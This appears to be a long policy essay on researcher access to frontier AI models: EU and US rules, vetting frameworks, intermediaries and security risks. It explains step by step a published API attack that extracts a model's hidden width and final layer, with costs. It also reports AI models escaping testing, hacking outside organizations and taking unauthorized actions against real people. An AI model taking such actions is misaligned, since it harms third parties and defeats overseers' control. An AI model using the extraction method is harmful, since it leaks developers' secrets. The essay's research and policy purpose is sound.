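| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody; similar disclosures | No right to examine a model | Similar, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
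| Three federal proposals, none of them law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Models; in one draft, also the company from inside | Before release, in one bill | The government could block dangerous models |

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The AI Act's strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that get more severe:

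1. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and similar records.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model.
3. Under Article 93, it can make the company reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to start an evaluation if a company's documents weren't enough to show whether it was complying. The office can also start one to investigate a systemic risk, without asking for documents first. The most obvious reason would be a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, but the office can act without one. It has to consult a board of member states beforehand, and its request for access has to give a reason and a deadline.

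The EU AI Act mentions only access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the European Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. Sam Altman promised evaluators something similar in September, but the Commission can fine OpenAI for refusing. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

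The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its next model on them.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a company, and whether they had a contract with that company or any other AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule on contracts covers ties to competitors, which the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, handles poorly. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. If they did, the Commission could hardly appoint METR or Apollo, since both have recently worked with the companies it would most want to examine. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the decision.

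The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation does not entitle them to publish their findings. The public could therefore learn very little from an evaluation that gives the Commission a great deal of information.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before August 2, the Commission, like everyone else, needed developers' permission to access their models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, which has unusual hacking ability. IAPP quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that once its powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

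According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, a step that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as preliminary to any formal investigation. Only some of these companies seem to have received the detailed safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that those questions covered what access companies give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations.

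In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office had asked both companies for more information by late November, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices.

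As of early December, the Commission hadn't announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine. Starting with questions is reasonable, and poor answers would give it grounds to evaluate a model. But it could have opened an evaluation because of systemic risk without waiting for answers, and the attack on Hugging Face gave it a good reason to do so.

### Models that a company hasn't released

The delay may be due to uncertainty over whether the powers cover a model that was still in testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this exclusion leaves a gap, and that the summer's incidents fall within it.

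The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that companies' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape from testing in May, which suggests it thinks the rules already applied then. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus.

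The Commission's reading works well for a model that the company later sells, since the company could otherwise ignore the risks the act requires it to manage until release. The reading is weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell, and OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an internal-only research model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part, and the Commission would have a much easier case for examining Sol. A short amendment covering models a company uses only internally would be better than years of litigation about what "placing on the market" means.

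### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Christoph notes that companies that don't sign the Code can expect more requests for information.

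The Code makes three promises that matter to external researchers:

- *Outside evaluation before release.* Signatories have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk and give them "appropriate" access, a word that Charnock and colleagues tried to turn into concrete levels. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.
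- *Free access after release.* Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing among applicants.
- *No retaliation.* Signatories won't take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or endanger the public, and they have to follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

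The last promise is close to the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024, since it covers account bans as well as lawsuits. It also sets a limit on delay, which Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't. Its main weakness is that it seems to protect only evaluators the company has accepted. Ines could apply under the published criteria, but she probably couldn't rely on the promise if she started jailbreaking from her own account without being accepted first.

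It is also unclear how well the companies are keeping these promises. The Commission has asked about evaluators' access, which should help it find out, but it hasn't published the answers. An open letter that Uuk summarizes complains that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

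These laws still help researchers, because an outsider can check a published claim against a model's behavior and a state can penalize false statements. But they don't help much with questions that require deep access. If a company publishes a policy of monitoring all its internal AI agents, neither law lets a researcher test the monitors.

A newer law in Illinois seems to go further. Huxiu reports that it explicitly covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and that state rules now apply to training, partly through annual third-party audits. Requiring an audit forces a company to give an outsider access, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it keeps some of the influence it has over voluntary evaluators.

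As of December 2026, Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that all three would set up evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ considerably in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, wouldn't set binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
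- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much like resident bank examiners. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have a separate bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the same department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If refusing access counted as one violation, a company that refused for a year would face penalties of up to about $91 million, a small fraction of what the EU could fine Alphabet.

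### Two White House interventions

Without a legal right, evaluators depend on politicians as well as companies, as two events in 2026 showed.

Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI decided which organizations could use their restricted cybersecurity models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. Then CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating who got access, and that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The dispute showed that a company's permission may not be enough if the government objects, though it wasn't mainly about safety research, since most of these partners wanted to secure their software.

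On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could presumably still buy an ordinary account after the launch, but it would have lost the chance to find problems beforehand.

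A government has decent reasons to want the first look at a model with serious hacking ability. But AISI is an ally's institute with a good record of breaking safeguards, and it had no way to appeal. A British access right wouldn't have fully solved this, because a company caught between two governments might side with its own. But it would at least have given the companies a legal reason to turn down an informal request, and made any refusal to admit AISI public and expensive.

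### Whether academics should have a right too

The AI Act gives academics only indirect routes to access. The Commission can appoint them as experts, but it then chooses the question they study. They can also bring evidence to the scientific panel, which may or may not issue an alert.

The best argument for giving academics their own right of access is that regulators mostly investigate risks they already suspect. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment were studying something else, and a regulator would have had no reason to look for it. Academics also publish their findings, while the Commission's experts work under confidentiality. If many people held the right, a government would also find it harder to block access by pressuring a single institution.

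The best argument against giving academics access rights is that a regulator answers to courts and legislators for how it uses its access, while thousands of academics would each make their own requests. Handling such requests has proved difficult under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, where regulators went nearly a year without approving any application for internal data.

Both arguments are easier to address if the right of access depends on what researchers want to examine. A legal right to grey-box access to released models would cover much of what academics said they needed, and companies have already sold some of this access to customers. Unreleased models, weights and internal messages are much more sensitive, so it makes sense to reserve access to them for regulators and their experts. The experts should then be able to publish a summary.

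### Objections to compelled access

Compelled access puts trade secrets at risk much as voluntary access does. But Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to security testers and potential buyers. The Commission's own rules also limit the risk by requiring it to request only the access that a particular evaluation needs.

Limited state capacity is the most serious practical problem in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety unit had 36 people when its powers began and about 40 in the autumn. If 40 people each work 45 weeks a year and spend a quarter of their time on evaluations, the unit has 450 person-weeks a year for this work. An evaluation as large as Apollo's planned pilot at OpenAI takes about 100 person-weeks, so the unit could manage four or five a year, far fewer than the number of models the leading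 companies release. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a nonprofit, has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

Outside experts could fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues would go further and build a profession of private auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" similar to the body that oversees accounting firms in the US. This would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, but it would take years, and Christoph warns that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

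**Constitutional limits.** American courts would probably uphold a well-designed inspection law. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels couldn't challenge a demand before complying. An AI law could avoid this problem by letting companies go to court first.

A right of access for academics would be legally riskier than one for government inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farms' property by letting union organizers onto their land, but it distinguished health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit. Making AI companies host academics in their offices looks a lot like the union rule, while making them admit government inspectors before they can release a model looks more like the exception.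 Remote access might avoid the problem because nobody enters the building, although companies could still argue that their trade secrets are property. Laws that only require disclosure also carry some legal risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define hate speech, because those parts probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech.

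**Capture by the industry.** A regulator that depends on companies for expertise may come to see risks the way they do. The small pool of evaluators makes this worse, since the people best able to examine OpenAI have often worked with it or would like to. The Commission's 12-month rule on contracts at least requires it to consider these ties. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move from companies to audit work or from audit work to companies.

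The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, another protection that doesn't depend on evaluators. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations. An OpenAI engineer who can't talk freely to Apollo could therefore contact the AI Office instead, but this would only help if its staff had time to read her message.

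## Vetting researchers and brokering access through intermediaries

Whether a company grants access or a law requires it, someone has to decide which researchers to admit, give them somewhere to work, and check what they take away. Statistical offices and medical researchers have done this for years with tax records and patient files, and AI companies could copy much of what they do.

### The Five Safes

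Many of these systems use a framework called the Five Safes, which the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003 to describe its own research facility. Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, explains it as five questions:

- *Safe projects*: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- *Safe people*: can the researchers be trusted to use it properly?
- *Safe settings*: does the place where they work limit unauthorized use?
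- *Safe data*: could the data itself reveal someone's identity?
- *Safe outputs*: could the published results?

Planners consider each question separately, assuming they can resolve the others, and then judge the whole arrangement. Safety is a matter of degree, and a strong control in one area can make up for a weak one in another. For example, a statistical office might publish a simplified dataset on its website and keep the detailed version in a locked room for a few approved people.

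An open-weight model is like the dataset on the website, because any remaining safeguards must be built into the file itself. The framework doesn't determine how much risk to accept or which projects deserve approval.

### One researcher in a US data center

Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, mostly on college campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks, where researchers can use confidential government records. Suppose an economist wants to use Census Bureau records to study hiring by small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes what she has to do:

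1. She submits a proposal showing that public data won't answer her question and that her project will benefit the bureau. The bureau takes up to 12 weeks to decide.
2. She applies for Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprints, a background check, an interview and a lifelong oath of confidentiality. She should allow at least three to four months.
3. She works in the center without a phone or internet access.
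4. She asks for permission to take out her results, which usually takes about six weeks. Until then, she can't discuss even her sample size outside the center.

If the first two steps take 12 weeks and four months, she starts work almost seven months after applying. She gets her first results out after more than eight months, even if the analysis takes no time.

US statistical agencies received only 317 applications through their shared portal in 2025, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Reviews took 53 days on average for requests to one agency and 129 days for requests to several. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets during the year. Most proposals probably succeed eventually. Georgetown FSRDC (2019) put the Census Bureau's approval rate at 70%.

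The British equivalent, the Secure Research Service, has a similar design but aims to check results within five days.

AI companies shouldn't copy the Census Bureau's rule that a project must benefit the organization holding the data. The bureau also forbids using its records for regulation or enforcement, which makes sense because people answered its surveys in confidence. An AI company with both rules could turn away anyone whose findings might embarrass it or interest a regulator.

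### OpenSAFELY

Unlike the economist, researchers who use OpenSAFELY can't look at the records they study. A University of Oxford team built the system, which covers the family doctors' records of more than 58 million English patients, with names and other direct identifiers removed.

To use OpenSAFELY, a researcher writes her analysis using dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes no real patients. OpenSAFELY then runs her code in the secure data centers that already store the records. She sees only the resulting tables and graphs, and two trained people have to approve these before she can take them out. Every run appears in a public log, and she has to publish her code, so patients can find out what she did with their data.

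Checking the results is usually quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022 and answered 91% of them within a week. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes. By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organizations had used the platform for more than 200 projects, according to OpenSAFELY.

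OpenSAFELY accepted only COVID-19 studies until February 2026, and it still depends on the companies that store the records. As of January, researchers couldn't use the records held by Optum, one of the two largest, because Optum and the National Health Service hadn't agreed on funding. An AI intermediary that ran experiments on a company's servers could lose access in the same way, even if its researchers were trustworthy.

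### YODA and Vivli

Clinical trials are a closer parallel to AI research in one respect, because the company that owns the data may not like what outsiders find. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 with Medtronic, a medical device company whose bone-growth product had become controversial. Medtronic gave Yale its trial data, and Yale commissioned two independent reviews. Both were published in 2013 and found that the product had little or no clinical advantage over the usual bone graft.

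In 2014, Johnson & Johnson let the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project decide which researchers could use its clinical trial data. Applicants propose a study, YODA reviews it, and approved researchers normally work on a secure platform. The company still supplies the data, but it can't deny access to researchers who are critical of it.

Vivli, a nonprofit that opened its platform in 2018, lets researchers search and request trials from many companies and universities in one place. Contributors can have an independent panel review requests or use their own process, so they can still decide who gets their data. Contracts and data preparation can also add months to a request on either platform.

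AI companies could adopt YODA's division of labor without giving anyone a copy of their weights. A university or nonprofit would choose the researchers, and the company would run the experiments.

### How approved access failed at UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, and its access procedures followed the Five Safes framework. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace.

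UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings offering its data for sale to approved research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original data files, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what those contained. UK Biobank thinks the people involved altered the data and exported it as if it were results. It believes nobody bought data through the listings.

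It closed the platform until it could check what researchers took out. An automated checker was already planned for early 2027. The Next Web reports that data had previously leaked dozens of times, partly because researchers published code that contained it.

UK Biobank had vetted the account holders but not the people using the accounts, and it had no output check to catch the mistake. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after approval. For AI, this would mean at least tying each session to one person, for example with a physical security key, and checking the logs for unusual activity. An intermediary should probably do the checking, because a company could learn an evaluator's test questions from the logs.

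### What vetting an AI researcher involves

To vet an AI researcher is to check whether she should have access that the public lacks. There are six main things to check:

| Check | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Official ID and a login tied to one person | Shows nothing about her intentions |
| Competence | Earlier work or a practical test | Relying on publications shuts out newcomers |
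| Purpose | A short plan with the question, methods and least access needed | A misuser can write a convincing plan |
| Institutional backing | An organization that accepts responsibility for her | Shuts out independent researchers |
| Security | Training, a protected computer or on-site work | Costs money |
| Conflicts of interest | Employers, investments, consulting and job discussions | Depends on honest disclosure |

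The checks should get stricter as access gets deeper. Ines wants to ask a public chatbot questions in Zulu about poison, and perhaps see its token probabilities, so proof of identity and a short plan should be enough. Someone who wants a helpful-only model months before release should have to pass all six checks.

Even then, vetting won't catch everyone. Aleksandr Kogan, who passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, was a qualified psychologist at a famous university and would probably have passed most of these checks. Vetting is better at discouraging casual misuse and making sure someone is accountable afterwards.

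The check on a project's purpose is the easiest for a company to abuse, because the company can call any unwelcome project a poor use of staff time. The reviewer should ask whether the research question is worth answering and whether the requested access fits it, and shouldn't consider how the results might make the company look.

### Trusted-access programs for cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI already vet some users through trusted-access programs for hacking requests. Security professionals need these programs because finding a flaw looks much the same whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

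Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. It admits organizations, so an individual can't join just by proving who she is.

Of the six checks, trusted access relies mostly on a user's identity and defensive purpose, while Glasswing relies heavily on her employer. In both, the company chooses who gets access, subject to government pressure, and neither is designed for people who want to study the model. A security engineer with trusted access can ask a model to look for vulnerabilities in her employer's software, but her access doesn't entitle her to attack the model's own safeguards or inspect its activations.

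Still, these programs weaken one excuse for denying safety researchers access. A company that can relax a model's refusals for a vetted security engineer can probably do the same for a vetted researcher testing how the model fails.

### Whom affiliation rules exclude

Many vetting processes require researchers to be affiliated with a university or similar organization, as the EU's platform law does for access to internal data. This excludes hobbyists, most freelancers and many journalists. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who exposed Meta's chatbot rules, wouldn't have qualified as an academic.

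National rules exclude even more people. To use a US data center, a researcher must have a US affiliation, must have lived in the country for 36 of the past 60 months, and can't work on the project from abroad. If AI companies copied this rule, a linguist in Durban couldn't get access to test a chatbot in Zulu, although she might be the best person to do it.

Less obvious requirements can have a similar effect. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), users need technical skills and a record of high-quality research. In *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, NHS England also asks applicants to the 2026 pilot for evidence that they have funding or will have it before they start. Newcomers may need access before they can get the publications and grants they need to qualify.

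An affiliation is useful because it gives the data holder someone to hold responsible. UK Biobank could ban whole hospitals after the breach, which gives other hospitals a reason to supervise their staff. But there are other ways to get some of this benefit.

One way to vet researchers is sponsorship. OpenSAFELY requires a senior figure in the health system to vouch for certain projects, such as audits of health services. A nonprofit could do the same for independent AI researchers, and lose its right to sponsor people if it was careless. Sponsors will tend to favor people they already know, though, so there should also be an open competition or a skills test.

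Another is graduated trust, in which researchers earn deeper access by using shallower access responsibly. US data centers make newcomers start in the secure room, and some agencies later let experienced researchers work remotely. OpenSAFELY pairs new users with an experienced researcher, who gradually helps them less. An AI program could start researchers on released models with token probabilities and fine-tuning, then allow remote experiments on activations, and reserve unreleased and helpful-only models for the last stage. Ines could reach the second stage without knowing anyone at the company. But a patient misuser could behave well for a while, so the last stage would still need the full set of checks.

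### What AI intermediaries do

An intermediary can select researchers, host their work or certify the results. Few organizations do all three. The table includes the medical precedents for comparison.

| Intermediary | Selecting people | Hosting work | Certifying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | Reviews requests for companies' trial data | Normally provides a secure platform | No |
| OpenSAFELY | The National Health Service approves projects | Runs code where the records are stored | Checks privacy, not whether findings are correct |
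| AISI and CAISI | Mostly use their own staff | Test models themselves | Report their own findings |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Gives researchers accounts | Runs experiments inside open-weight models | No |
| OpenMined | Leaves approval to the owner | Builds software for remote analysis | No |
| National AI Research Resource | Awards resources to US projects | Connects researchers to computing and models | No |
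| AVERI | No | No | Develops standards for auditors |

The government institutes have the best access of the AI organizations discussed here, including to unreleased models, but they mostly use it for their own tests. An academic with a good idea for a test has to persuade AISI to run it. A government can also cut off an institute's access, as the White House's request in September showed.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with US government funding, comes closest to the deep interface that Shevlane imagined in 2022. A researcher writes an experiment in a software library called NNsight, for example to read certain activations or change them halfway through an answer. The library sends the instructions to a shared computer that already has a large model running and returns the results, so she doesn't need to buy or rent enough hardware to run the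 model herself. The service runs open-weight models, so she can't use it to study ChatGPT, but it shows that remote white-box research is practical. A company offering the same service for a closed model would need to limit how much it returned to researchers.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds tools that let researchers run computations on material they can't see. In its usual design, the researcher writes code against a mock version of the data, and the data's owner reviews the code, runs it on the real data, and returns the result. This is much like OpenSAFELY, except that the owner decides what to run.

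OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and AISI on secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that keep their contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The company can put in a model and the evaluator can put in a test without either seeing what the other put in. The evaluator can then reuse the test without worrying that the company has trained on it. Their 2024 trial tested the method on an old public model, not a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

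The National AI Research Resource, a US program that started as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers computing power, datasets and access to models. Companies contribute some of these resources, and Klyman and colleagues suggest that the companies' credits could help more researchers get access. A public program would then have a say in who gets the credits, but these credits, like those that companies award directly, don't change what a researcher may do with a model.

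AVERI, founded by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, focuses on how people should judge an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. (The Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues propose describe what evaluators could use.) The first assurance level matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do the work that the top two levels require. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors for particular specialties and having a conclusion lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major update to the model.

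The company usually has to host the work because it won't want its weights to leave. That is a good reason to have others choose the researchers and certify the results. If the company does those jobs too, outsiders add little besides labor. An intermediary that did all three jobs would be judging work by people it had chosen. Dividing the jobs takes time, and the delay may be similar to the extra time US statistical agencies take to review requests involving several agencies.

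### A white-box project under the Five Safes

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know whether a closed model recognizes tests without mentioning it. She plans to train probes on its activations during tests and realistic conversations. If she finds a pattern that distinguishes them, she will suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. The Five Safes cover most of what she and the company would need to agree on:

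| | Patient records | Her project |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Would the study benefit the public? | Is evaluation awareness worth studying, and does it require activations? |
| People | Has she had privacy training? | Has she passed the six checks, and does only she use her login? |
| Settings | Can she copy the records? | Can she copy the weights, and can the model reach the internet? |
| Data | Could the records identify a patient? | Which version of the model does she need, and with which safeguards? |
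| Outputs | Do the tables reveal anything about a person? | Do the results reveal trade secrets or dangerous instructions? |

The analogy with patient records starts to fail on internet access, because a record can leak but a model can also act on its own. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, the model took unauthorized actions against real people. A safe setting for AI therefore has to contain the model as well as the researcher.

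An evaluator can also misuse a model without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. If the answer is short, she can memorize it, and a check of her files would not reveal this. The host would have to monitor her questions while she works. OpenSAFELY avoids the need for such monitoring by never showing researchers a patient's record.

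Checking outputs is harder too. Statistical offices can protect people by publishing totals and removing small groups, but a single sentence can contain a trade secret, and a single prompt can be a dangerous jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that even token probabilities, which look harmless, can reveal details of a model's size and design. The checker would have to understand AI security, but the people who understand a particular model best usually work for the company that made it.

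The largest practical problem is that an interpretability researcher can't specify all her experiments in advance, because she uses each result to decide what to try next. An epidemiologist can often write most of her analysis before she sees any results, and in the first 84 OpenSAFELY projects to use output checking, the median number of requests per project was two. If every result took two days to check, the interpretability researcher could complete only ten steps in 20 business days. If she ran 20 experiments a day, she would produce 400 results in that time, almost as many as the 447 requests OpenSAFELY's checkers received in 16 months.

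She would be better off with something like the US data center, where she could see results immediately and need clearance only for those she wanted to take out. The reviewers would approve a set of methods, such as training probes and suppressing patterns, and a limit on computing power. She would need new approval only to go beyond these. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* already asks users to save most requests for final results, because each review takes so much work.

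This gives her more chances to see something secret or dangerous, so the company should give her access to the least dangerous version of the model that she can use to answer her question. She is studying how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, so she needs the version that customers use, with its refusals intact. She could also debug her code on an open-weight model first, much as OpenSAFELY's users practice on dummy data, although some of the code would probably need changes to run on a model with a different design.

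## Weighing research value against security and misuse risk

Companies often cite security when they limit outsiders' access. The concern is reasonable, but different kinds of access create different risks, and a safeguard against one risk may do nothing about another.

### Five risks and the access that creates them

| Risk | Access that creates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy of the weights, or a white-box interface that returns too much | Someone posts the file online |
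| Leakage of trade secrets | Process access and on-site work; to a small extent, token probabilities | An evaluator remembers a training method |
| Misuse of a model without safeguards | Helpful-only models, fine-tuning, disabled classifiers | A tester gets help with a cyberattack |
| Publication of dangerous findings | Any level, including black-box | A paper includes a working jailbreak |
| Burden on staff | Every level, but mostly process access and on-site work | Engineers stop work to answer questions |

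Ines tests a public chatbot in Zulu. The only risks she creates are that she might publish something dangerous and perhaps make a little work for the company's staff. She can't steal the model's weights because she has no access to them, and criminals can already buy the same kind of account. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells to the public.

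The burden that external access places on staff is easy to overlook because it isn't a security risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power.

### How an API can leak part of a model

In 2024, researchers used token probabilities to extract part of a model that its owner had kept secret.

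Before a language model picks its next token, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is the hidden vector, *W* is the table of weights, and *z* is the list of scores the model uses to calculate its probabilities. Companies often keep the length of *h*, called the model's hidden width, secret because it gives a clue to the model's size.

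Suppose a toy model knows only four tokens and has a hidden width of two. Its table *W* has the rows (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "never". Three prompts give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that row C equals 1.4 times row A plus 0.2 times row B. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here it is two, the same as the hidden width.

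The outsider can also reconstruct *W*, though not exactly. Doubling every number in *W* and halving every number in *h* would leave the scores unchanged, so the outsider can't tell from the scores which version the model uses.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to real models, starting with open ones as a check. On a Pythia model with a hidden width of 2,048, the rank rose with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048.

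Commercial APIs didn't return every token's score. OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a bonus large enough to push them into the top five, beside a reference token. They then compared the five probabilities and subtracted the bonus to recover the scores. To find the model's width, they needed slightly more prompts than the width and, for each prompt, the scores of slightly more tokens than the width. For a width of 2,048, this takes at least 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or about a million, queries.

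These queries were cheap because they were very short. Finding the widths of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost $1 and $2, and extracting their entire final layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of those two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they didn't do it, to keep the weights secure.

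OpenAI had given permission in advance, and it confirmed that the widths were right. At OpenAI's request, the paper leaves out the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the paper suggests is to stop users from combining the bonus with token probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be used together.

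This is a small leak of a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond the final layer and no immediate practical use for it. A company can also prevent much of the leak without shutting out researchers. To learn how close the chatbot came to answering her, Ines needs token probabilities but not the bonus.

### The argument against deep access

The argument for keeping outsiders at shallow levels goes like this:

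1. Deep access makes theft or misuse more likely.
2. The expected harm from this exceeds the value of the research.
3. No arrangement keeps the research value without the risk.

Deep access adds some risk because it gives spies more people to bribe and hackers more people to trick. How much risk it adds depends on how well the company already protects its models.

RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data center. It then defined five security levels:

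| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, logged visitors |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
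| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach security level 5. Level 3 is the most relevant to evaluators because it is the first to cover people who already have some access. A company below level 3 can't fully trust its defenses against its own employees, and has even less reason to trust them against outside evaluators.

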